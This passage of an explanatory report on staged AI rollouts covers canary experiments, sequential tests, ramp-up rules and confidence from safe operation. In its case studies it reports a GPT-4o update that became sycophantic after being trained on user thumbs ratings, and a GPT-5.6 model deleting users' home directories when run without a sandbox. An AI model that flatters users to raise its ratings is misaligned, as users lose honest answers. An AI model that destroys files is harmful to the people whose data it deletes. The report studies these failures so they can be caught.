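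OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a *reward signal*, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

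Thumbs ratings were also among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests, so the company was judging the update partly by a signal it had just trained the model to raise. A larger test of the same kind would probably have strengthened the case for the wrong decision.

Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI said it would now treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early phase with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations.

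### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within days of releasing it to everyone. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

On August 5, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on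 Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Changes on August 25 and 26 led to two more faults, and Anthropic did not say what share of requests either one affected. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most probable next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding that second fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

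Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups did not reveal the decline that users were reporting. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Because the symptoms differed between platforms, the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the fault first appeared, but took longer to extend the fix to every platform.

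Anthropic then developed tests that distinguish more reliably between working and broken setups, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on production systems and build tools to investigate complaints without weakening privacy. The continuous production tests seem the most important, because the routing fault was not in the model, and testing the same model on a correctly configured server would not have revealed it.

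### Similar faults in 2026

A comparable episode in spring 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users disliked the change and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by employees all failed to catch the bug. An unrelated change in how the tool displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public versions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

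The third change, on April 16, was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation. One of them showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. It now plans to have more employees use the exact public version, to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, and to use a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable.

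Some serious faults are too rare to show up in averages. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to the explanation Willison (2026) quotes, this happened mostly when users had given the model full access without a sandbox. The model would try to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly delete the user's home directory. A few detailed reports were enough to identify these conditions, which a satisfaction score could not have revealed.

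### Who acts on an alert

Monitoring prevents harm only if the person who receives a warning can act on it or quickly reach someone who can. The Australian Government's *Statement 35*, part of its guidance for public agencies that use AI, requires phased rollouts and change management, which typically includes approvals and a recorded reason for each update. It also recommends real-time alerts during deployment. When companies describe their failures, they write much less about who had the authority to act than about what they measured. GPT-4o's testers could voice doubts, but other people decided whether to launch. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such doubts, but has not said how much doubt is enough.

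In the refund shop, crashes and slow responses should alert the engineer on duty, who should be able to send all traffic back to the incumbent without asking anyone. Quality alerts should go to both that engineer and the team that built the challenger, because the team knows the system best but also has the most reason to explain away a bad figure. Expanding the rollout can wait until a named person outside the team approves it. Support staff also need a direct line to the engineer, since they may be the first to notice that three customers have reported the same strange refusal.

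## How fast should exposure grow, and what should halt it?

Before a canary starts, the refund shop's engineers should write down how bad the results must be for traffic to return to the incumbent, and how good they must be for the challenger to serve more customers. Both rules have to distinguish a real difference between the versions from chance, which is much easier if the engineers run the canary as an experiment.

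### The canary as an experiment

The shop's software assigns each customer to a version using a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns a customer number into what looks like a random number from 0 to 99. During a 1% canary, customers with a 0 get the challenger, and customers with a 99 get the incumbent and form the control group. Everyone else also gets the incumbent but is left out of the comparison. At 5%, the challenger serves numbers 0 to 4, and the control group is 95 to 99. Because a customer's number never changes, a customer who is refused can't retry with the other version, and engineers can trace an appeal made weeks later to the version that issued the refusal.

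Zhao and colleagues keep the two groups equal at every stage, even though this leaves out most of the incumbent's customers. Equal groups avoid Simpson's paradox, which can make one version look worse because it served more of its requests on a harder day. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and both get 2% of requests wrong on Monday and 4% on a busy Tuesday. If the challenger serves 1% of requests on Monday and 50% on Tuesday, it gets 3.96% wrong over the two days. The incumbent, which handled most of its requests on Monday, gets 2.67% wrong.

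The engineers also have to choose the smallest decline they would call harmful, which determines how much data they need. Suppose they choose half a percentage point, a fall from 98% to 97.5% correct, which at full scale means 1,000 more mistakes a day. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a guide drawn from Microsoft's rollouts, gives a rule of thumb for a test that engineers check once. The sample size for each group should be 16 times the variance of the measure, divided by the square of the difference to be detected. At 98% correct, the variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so the shop needs about 12,500 requests per group. Detecting a quarter of a point would take four times as many.

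### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If engineers check a canary only once, at a sample size they fixed beforehand, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of canaries where the versions do not differ. In practice they check every hour and halt at the first bad result, and each check is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. The false alarm rate is about 8% with two evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

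The false-alarm rate keeps rising as a test is checked repeatedly. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) found that continuous checking more than doubled the rate within 10,000 observations, and they point out that a false alarm becomes certain if the test runs forever. As data accumulate, the difference an ordinary test tolerates shrinks at the same pace as typical random differences, so an unusually bad streak will eventually cross the limit.

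Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 canaries comparing identical versions and ran each test after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two ordinary tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs, and a sequential test gave none. Developers at Netflix had been rechecking ordinary tests during real canaries, and the paper warns that such alarms send people looking for faults that do not exist.

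### A test that allows repeated checks

Zhao and colleagues monitor Uber's rollouts with the *mixture sequential probability ratio test*. It asks how much better the data fit a real difference between the versions than no difference at all. Let $\hat\delta$ be the measured difference in average outcome and $V$ its variance. For any possible true difference $\delta$, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if $\delta$ is true, divided by their probability if the true difference is zero. Nobody knows $\delta$, so the test averages the ratio over a normal distribution of possible differences with mean 0 and variance $\tau$:

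$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\tau}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau\,\hat\delta^2}{2V(V+\tau)}\right)$$

The ratio $\Lambda$ starts at 1. If the versions do not differ, it is a *martingale*, which means that its expected value after the next observation equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and quits on reaching 20 must still have 1 on average, so at most one game in twenty can reach 20. Similarly, an engineer who halts when $\Lambda$ reaches $1/\alpha$ will raise a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, however often they look.

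The proof by Johari and colleagues requires the ratio to be a martingale under the null hypothesis, when the versions do not differ. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly write that it is a martingale "under alternative hypothesis", when the versions do differ. In that case the ratio tends to grow, which sets off the alarm.

Setting $\Lambda = 1/\alpha$ and solving for $\hat\delta$ gives the confidence interval in the Uber paper:

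$$\hat\delta \pm \sqrt{\frac{V(V+\tau)}{\tau}\left(-2\log\alpha-\log\frac{V}{V+\tau}\right)}$$

The shop halts the rollout when the whole interval lies below zero. Suppose it sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\tau$ to 0.005², to match the half-point decline it wants to catch. After 10,000 requests per group, $V$ is 2 × 0.0196 / 10,000, and the interval extends 0.60 percentage points either side of the measured difference, compared with 0.39 points for an ordinary single-look interval. If the challenger measures half a point worse, the difference would be significant under the ordinary test but would not yet halt the rollout under the sequential test. At 50,000 requests per group, the sequential interval narrows to 0.28 points either side, and the same half-point fall triggers a halt.

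A measured half-point fall first triggers the sequential test at about 14,500 requests per group, compared with 6,000 for a single look. The sequential test needs more requests because it allows looks at any time. Large faults trigger it much sooner. The bad challenger from earlier, which is right only 96% of the time, would trigger it after about 2,050 requests per group, or just over a day of a 1% canary.

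The choice of $\tau$ affects how quickly the test reacts, and any value fixed in advance keeps the false alarm rate below its limit. But Zhao and colleagues recalculate $\tau$ as the sample grows, setting it to about 3.84 times $V$. This makes the test's threshold about 3.09 standard errors at every sample size. A constant threshold has the same weakness as the ordinary test's lower one, because random variation will eventually cross it if monitoring continues long enough. False alarms in their trials stayed at 4% or lower, so this probably matters little over a few days, but a team that monitors a system for months should fix $\tau$ at the start.

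The formula for $V$ also assumes that observations are independent, but ten claims from one customer are not. Zhao and colleagues correct for this with a *jackknife*. They divide users at random into, say, ten groups, then recalculate the average with each group left out in turn. The variation among these averages gives a reliable estimate of $V$. In a comparison on a week of real data, with 168 hourly checks, the uncorrected test produced too many false alarms, while the jackknife kept the false alarm rate under 5%. The jackknife needs only each group's totals, so the company does not have to store and process every event.

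### Three rules for raising the share

Zhao and colleagues compare three ramp-up rules that run alongside the same alarm.

*Time-based ramp-up* increases exposure on a schedule, such as Uber's one-day stages, unless the alarm goes off. The rule is easy to understand, but the pace does not depend on the data.

*Power-based ramp-up* aims to collect enough data to detect the smallest harmful effect. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If $v_c$ and $v_t$ are the variances of a single outcome in the control and treatment groups, the sequential test needs on average about

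$$E[N]\approx\frac{v_c+v_t}{\delta^2}\bigl(\log(-2\log\alpha)-2\log\alpha\bigr)$$

cases per group to detect a true difference $\delta$. Half of all runs or so take longer than this, so the authors fitted a correction to simulations. To detect the effect with probability $1-\beta$, they multiply by $0.35-0.79\log\beta$. For the shop's half-point decline, the average is about 12,200 requests per group, and 80% power takes about 19,800. The shop would get these in a day at 10% of traffic, or in ten days at 1%.

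If the measured difference is larger than the minimum harmful effect, the rule uses the measured difference to calculate the sample size. When a challenger seems a full point worse, it takes only about 4,900 requests per group to check whether it really is, so fewer customers have to take part. A cap limits how much the share can grow at each stage.

*Risk-based ramp-up* limits the harm directly. The shop decides how many extra mistakes $C$ it can tolerate during the rollout, and what probability $R$ of exceeding that number it accepts. It combines earlier expectations with the data so far to get a *posterior distribution* for the true difference, which here is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If $N$ is the total number of requests the challenger serves, the rule requires

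$$\Pr(N\delta\le -C)\le R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le\frac{-C}{m+s\,\Phi^{-1}(R)}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(R)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $R$. Suppose the shop tolerates 100 extra mistakes with a risk of 0.1, and the posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.002, roughly what 10,000 requests per group would give. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the challenger may serve about 39,000 requests in all. If the evidence looked slightly bad, with a mean of −0.002, the limit would fall to about 22,000.

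With a limit of 39,000 and 10,000 requests already served, 29,000 remain. On a day with 200,000 requests, that allows a share of 14.5%. The paper then intends to keep the share from falling and to cap it at 50%, but the printed formula has the minimum and maximum the wrong way round:

$$p_{t+1}=\max\!\left(\min\!\left(p_t,\frac{n^*}{\hat n}\right),0.5\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the present share, $n^*$ the number of further requests allowed and $\hat n$ the expected traffic. With a present share of 5%, this formula would send half of all customers to the challenger. Swapping the two operations gives the intended 14.5%. Copying the formulas causes another problem when the challenger looks good enough that the chance of any loss is below $R$. The denominator in the formula for $n^*$ then turns positive, and the result is zero further requests when there should be no limit.

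### What the Uber study found

Zhao and colleagues tested the rules by simulation and on a week of hourly data from one real feature that had caused no regression. They ran 200 trials of each kind. In half of the comparisons the two groups got the same version, and in the other half the authors added an artificial change to the treatment group, averaging 5% of the measured value. They allowed the final rollout only once there was a 90% chance of detecting a 5% change. On the real data the rules performed as follows:

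| Ramp-up rule | Hours to full rollout, no change | Hours to detection, artificial change | Cases used before detection | Average loss | Trials over the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 67 | 58 | 11,126 | 135 | 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 63 | 52 | 10,981 | 141 | 22% |
| Power-based | 60 | 54 | 9,282 | 124 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 52 | 44 | 9,438 | 127 | 12% |

All of them detected the change in at least 97% of trials and gave false alarms in 1.5% or fewer. The risk-based rule found the fault 14 hours sooner than the slow timetable, mainly because it gave the new version to more people early on. The loss fell much less, from 135 to 127, so detection time alone is a poor measure of safety.

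The evidence for the more sophisticated rules is modest. The 200 trials all reshuffle one week of data from one product, so they are not 200 different rollouts. The artificial fault was also large and present from the first hour. A fault that appears only under heavy load would favour a slower rule. In the simulated data, the slow timetable exceeded the loss limit in 5% of trials. The risk-based rule exceeded it in about 10%, which its settings allowed. The authors recommend starting with a timetable, which they consider safe enough for most business purposes.

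Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to replace preset limits with a program that learns when to move between stages. They used a record of 136 software defects and weighed delivery time against downtime. The learned policies did nearly three times worse on each measure than the best fixed waiting times. Those waiting times were a demanding benchmark because they were chosen using the full record, but the result gives no reason yet to prefer a learned schedule.

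### When a small share is safer

The number of people a fault harms before it is detected depends mostly on how many cases the test needs. If the shop's challenger has an error rate half a percentage point higher, it makes about 72 extra mistakes over the 14,500 requests needed to detect the difference. Those mistakes occur over a week if the challenger gets 1% of traffic, or over about 17 hours if it gets 10%.

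Starting with a small share of traffic matters more when feedback is late. If the shop learns the true outcomes after two weeks, the same challenger at 1% of traffic makes about 140 further mistakes during the wait, compared with 1,400 at 10%. A small share also matters when one mistake can be severe, or when a fault might hit every customer at once. The shop should therefore base its early shares on the delay in its feedback and the worst plausible harm. Once it has ruled out crashes and gross errors, and clerks are grading a sample promptly, it has little reason to stay at 1%.

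LinkedIn reached a similar conclusion. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and that each went through four increases in exposure, of about six days each, before reaching all users. Staff spent about as long at 5% as at 50%, and many believed that a small share was cheaper however long it lasted. If a change cut revenue by 1%, too little to detect at a 10% share, two weeks at 10% would lose as much revenue as 1.4 days at full exposure, and the company would still not know about the problem. It would detect the problem in two days at 50%, and lose only as much as in one day at full exposure.

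LinkedIn's rule multiplies the size of a change by the share of traffic it affects and the proposed rollout share, then compares the result with a tolerance. If the shop tolerated an overall decline of 0.1%, a challenger that makes 0.5% fewer correct decisions could serve at most 20% of customers. LinkedIn's steps were 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so the challenger would stop at 10%. The rule treats very small shares as larger than they are, so that a terrible experience for a few users can still block the rollout. Unexpected improvements can also block it, because LinkedIn had seen apparent improvements that turned out to be bad. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, which test users seemed to like, is another reason for this precaution.

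Before exposure reaches 50%, the rule allows up to a 20% chance of calling a risky increase tolerable, but only a 1% chance of blocking a tolerable one. If the data are still undecided after seven days, it recommends proceeding with the increase. The experiment stays at 50% for at least a week because the comparison is most precise there. These settings suit a website whose owner can find and reverse a bad change quickly. They are too lenient for a refund model, since money refunded to a swindler can't be recovered.

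Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. In 58% of them, it recommended going beyond 5% after one day, and a week of data would have led to the same recommendation in all of those cases. It reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time the experiments had actually taken. The replay shows that the rule is quick and that more data rarely changes its recommendations, but not that the experiments it approved were harmless. Li, Mao and Bojinov later proposed an automatic successor that sets each stage's share under a risk limit. The limit covers the whole release, so losses at one stage reduce the risk allowed at the next.

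### Netflix and Microsoft

A new version of Netflix's app may start films as quickly as before on average but make people with slow connections wait much longer. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of waiting times. In one canary, their test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing anything. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These speeds depend on Netflix's enormous traffic and on measurements that arrive immediately, so a test of refund decisions could not match them.

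The same test can conclude that two versions are close enough, once the interval shows that their distributions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance at any point. This takes far more data than raising an alarm. For a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, their formula guarantees an answer within about 1.3 million observations per group, which would take the shop 13 days to collect at 50%. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a way to shorten such tests by using what engineers already know about each device to remove some of the noise from the comparison.

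As Microsoft expands a rollout, it changes who takes part as well as how many. Xia and colleagues describe four rings: the product's developers and volunteers, other employees, outside users who sign up for early versions, and everyone else. Each ring has its own experiment and pass criteria. The first ring has only a few hundred people and can reveal only large faults, so it passes if no serious bug or crash worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10%. Microsoft can detect guardrail changes of about 3% among early outside users and about 0.5% among the full public. The system can shut down a rollout automatically if the harm is extreme.

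Among several hundred rollouts of Microsoft Office, 35% of those in the first two rings significantly moved a guardrail metric, and 79% of these did so within three days. A second week would reveal such a movement in an estimated 3% more rollouts, so a week is usually long enough in these rings, but not in later ones, where people use the product in more varied ways. In one later ring, users praised a new mobile view in Word for Android. The experiment showed that the view helped the 30% who edited documents, but people who only read them used the app less, so Microsoft redesigned the feature.

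Engineers can also stage a change by something other than the number of users it reaches. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that gradually removes or replaces one of a model's inputs, usually by 1% to 10% a day, and lets engineers reverse the change without retraining the model.

### Deadlines and people who wait

An always-valid test can run indefinitely, but product teams have deadlines. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Meta that checks results on a preset schedule, once a day from day 5. Each check calculates the probability that the new version will pass the ordinary test on the last day. The team launches if that probability is high enough and gives up if it is low enough. On about 2,000 real experiments, this cut the average duration by 43.1%, from 14 days to 8, and kept the false launch rate to 10%. The method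 is a rule for advancing, and a team that used it as its only halt rule would let a crash continue until day 5.

The guarantee holds only if experimenters stop when the method tells them to, but they often wait for more data. If they ignore a signal to give up, the new version gets extra chances to pass by luck, and the false launch rate rises above its limit. Perini and colleagues want software to carry out the decision, with exceptions only for data problems the team defined beforehand.

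In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a language model analyses experiments and may decline a launch that the fixed rule allows, but it cannot launch when the rule does not. The refund shop could give its staff the same kind of authority. Anyone on duty could halt the challenger on a hunch, but a hunch would not be enough to expand it.

### Many metrics, daily cycles and shared queues

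LinkedIn watches over a hundred metrics in each experiment. If 100 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in 99.4% of harmless rollouts. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of metrics, so each of the 100 gets 0.05%. At 10,000 requests per group, this widens the shop's interval only from 0.60 points to 0.88. For most of its metrics, LinkedIn instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. This catches more real problems but leads to some wasted investigations. A reasonable compromise is to use Bonferroni for the few metrics that halt a rollout automatically and false discovery control for the rest, which people will look at anyway.

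When there are several key metrics, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the power-based ramp-up rule should use the largest sample any of them requires, and the risk-based rule should use the smallest exposure any of them allows.

Daily cycles affect both versions equally, so a simultaneous control group removes much of the problem. But the customers who appear on the first day are disproportionately heavy users, and weekend customers may file different claims, so LinkedIn insists on a full week at 50%. Returning customers also make each extra day less informative. If results on any two days have a correlation of 0.3, 14 days provide about as much information as three independent days, according to the formula that Perini and colleagues use. An engineer who treated them as 14 independent days would trust the result far too much.

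Comparisons also fail when one group affects the other. If both groups share a queue and the challenger sends more claims to clerks, customers of both versions wait longer, and the measured difference in waiting time stays near zero. The shop could assign whole regions, each with its own clerks, to one version or the other. But with 20 regions it has only 20 units to compare, so it must run a longer test or accept that it can detect only large effects. Comparing the total queue with its usual length is a crude but necessary backup.

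Changes tested on shared computers can also affect systems outside the test. *FIRE* (2026) describes this risk on an experimentation platform that sends realistic traffic to the changes. The platform's engineers isolate some of the outside systems, monitor others, and limit how many machines the test traffic can reach.

Counting the requests in each group can expose some broken comparisons. If the shop assigns equal groups but records 10,000 requests for the incumbent and 9,500 for the challenger, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. Perhaps the challenger crashes on difficult claims before they are recorded, which would make its accuracy look better than it is. Xia and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a *sample ratio mismatch* and say that it typically invalidates the results completely. When companies buy a product for their employees, a rollout may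 proceed through companies and through the people in them, so *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025), from LinkedIn, proposes checking the ratio at both levels.

### When no alarm is not enough

After one day at 1%, the shop has 2,000 requests per group. If the two versions have made the same number of mistakes, the alarm does not go off, but the interval for the difference in their error rates still extends about 1.5 percentage points either side of zero. The challenger could be 1.5 points worse, which would mean roughly 3,000 extra mistakes a day at full scale.

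The shop halts if the whole interval is below zero and expands to everyone only if the whole interval is above −0.5 points, the decline it defined as harmful at the start. Otherwise it keeps collecting data. If the versions perform equally, the shop can expand after about 14,500 requests per group. Even with 50,000 per group, the interval would include a decline of 0.28 points, or 560 extra mistakes a day, so "safe to expand" always means safe within a margin the shop has chosen to accept.

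That margin covers only what the shop measures, for the customers it has served so far. An interval for overall accuracy could hide a large decline among Polish speakers, and it doesn't account for a kind of fraud that starts next month. Very rare accidents need a separate calculation, because a canary of 50,000 requests will probably contain none.

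## How much safe operation is enough to expand?

Suppose the refund agent could send one customer's bank details to another. The shop would consider even one such leak very serious, but neither version of the agent has ever caused one. The tests described so far compare two error rates, so they are of little use when both counts are zero. The shop needs a different rule for advancing, one that sets how many cases the agent must handle without a leak before its exposure can increase by a given amount.

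### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a request leads to a grave error. If requests are independent, the chance of seeing no grave error in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The engineers look for the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

$$e^{-np}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

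The *rule of three* states that $n$ cases without a failure rule out failure rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If a shop has handled 40,000 requests without a grave error, the limit is 3 in 40,000. At 200,000 requests a day, that limit still allows up to 15 grave errors a day.

The shop needs 600,000 requests without a grave error, or three days of its entire traffic, to show that such errors would average less than one a day at full scale. To show that they would average less than one a year, it needs three years of its entire traffic without a grave error, or 300 years of a canary that receives 1% of traffic.

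A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If some fatal crashes occur, measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same cars. Test driving can provide good evidence about more common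 harms much sooner. Reported injuries, for example, are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test for them.

### Requirements that nobody can verify in advance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already made the general argument. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, verifying that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is over 300 years of non-stop flying by the whole fleet.

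Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for long periods of operation. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. The faults that appear most often get fixed first, so each later fix removes less of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

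In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held this view, but explained that the limit on what anyone can verify depends on the system and the evidence about it. They rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. For example, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, though engineers then have to judge whether the simulator is accurate. When nobody can verify that a system meets a requirement, society can keep the system out of service, accept it with limited confidence, or relax the requirement at first. Littlewood and Strigini regard relaxing it as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating their evidence.

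### Bootstrapping confidence

A developer can ask the more modest question of whether the next year of operation is likely to pass without an accident. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this question into a rule for when to expand. Some initial confidence in the system's safety justifies a small amount of operation, and if no accident occurs, that record justifies more.

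The developer first states a *prior*, the probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident by itself. Suppose $P$ is 0.92. There is then an 8% chance that the system has a fault that causes an accident with some unknown probability $q$ per trip. An ordinary Bayesian calculation also requires the developer to say how likely each value of $q$ is, and hardly anyone could justify the answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead uses the least favourable possibility consistent with what the developer stated.

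Now suppose the system completes $T$ trips safely. The chance that it will also complete the next $kT$ trips safely is

$$R=\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x},\qquad x=(1-q)^T$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first $T$ trips without an accident. With $P=0.92$ and $k=5$, the least favourable value of $x$ is about 0.69. Such a fault would have had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far, and has an 84% chance of causing an accident in the next period, which is five times as long. A much more frequent fault would probably have shown itself already, and a much rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer. Even in this worst case, $R$ is just over 0.95.

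The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which $R$ stays at or above the required level. With a prior of 0.92, the horizon at 95% confidence is five times the past operation. If the shop could justify that prior, its 40,000 clean requests would support another 200,000, or one day at full scale. If that day also passed without a grave error, the 240,000 clean requests would support six more days.

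Under the rule of three, the same evidence was consistent with 15 grave errors a day. The difference comes from the prior. An engineer who is 92% sure that there is no dangerous fault already gives any future period, however long, at least a 92% chance of being safe. The 40,000 clean requests raise that chance by only three percentage points for the next day. The prior also limits the chance of ever having an accident to at most 8%, so the 5% risks at successive stages do not keep adding up.

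Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior that different horizons require:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Calendar time, as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
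| 100 | 9.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For the longest horizon, the prior has to be about as high as the final confidence, so past operation adds almost nothing. The method is most useful for short steps. A developer who starts out only 50% sure that there is no dangerous fault can still expand by a fifth of past operation with 95% confidence.

### What happens when a fleet grows

With a fixed number of vehicles, one safe year supports five more. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After a time $t$, the horizon $h$ in calendar time therefore satisfies

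$$(t+h)^2=(k+1)\,t^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

For $k=5$, this gives a future period 1.45 times as long as the past one, so one safe year supports about 17 more months of operation. The production rate does not matter as long as it is constant.

A jump in production shortens the horizon. After five years of steady growth, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the factory then quadruples its output, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover. The drop can be much larger at the end of a pilot. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate safely for two years, which would support ten more years of operation if the fleet stayed the same size. When production starts at ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If the factory makes only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

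A gate should therefore use the horizon that will apply after the expansion. The shop's 200,000 requests would last 100 days in a 1% canary but only one day at full scale. If a grave error takes two weeks to discover, a one-day horizon is far too short, because the agent would have run well past it before anyone knew.

### Is the prior believable?

Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a complex driving system is free of dangerous faults. They find such confidence more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a vehicle in a mine approaches an obstacle too fast. The shop would have the same difficulty with a language model, but it might have better grounds for confidence in a short program that blocks any message containing an account number other than the recipient's.

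For a more complex system, the developer can replace "no dangerous fault" with "an accident rate below some small bound". Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the next test period will have no accidents. That period can then include about three times as much driving as all past operation. The developer could run one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. These 13 vehicle-months would support 39 more, or 4.3 months with nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation works for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, over which the bound itself allows a 1% chance of an accident. Beyond that, the developer also needs other evidence, such as more simulation or verification, because even a billion safe trips could not bring the predicted accident rate below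 the bound.

The chance that a safety claim is simply wrong can matter more than the claim itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), consider a claim that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of the claim and thinks that, if it is wrong, the rate could be as high as one in a thousand. The worst-case risk on the next use is then

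$$0.99\times10^{-9}+0.01\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-5}$$

which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change this, but halving the doubt would halve the risk.

Such mistakes do happen. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control system of the first Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. Such studies would be the best basis for a prior, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the evidence was missing and that nobody was even recording how often software properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

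### New versions and new places

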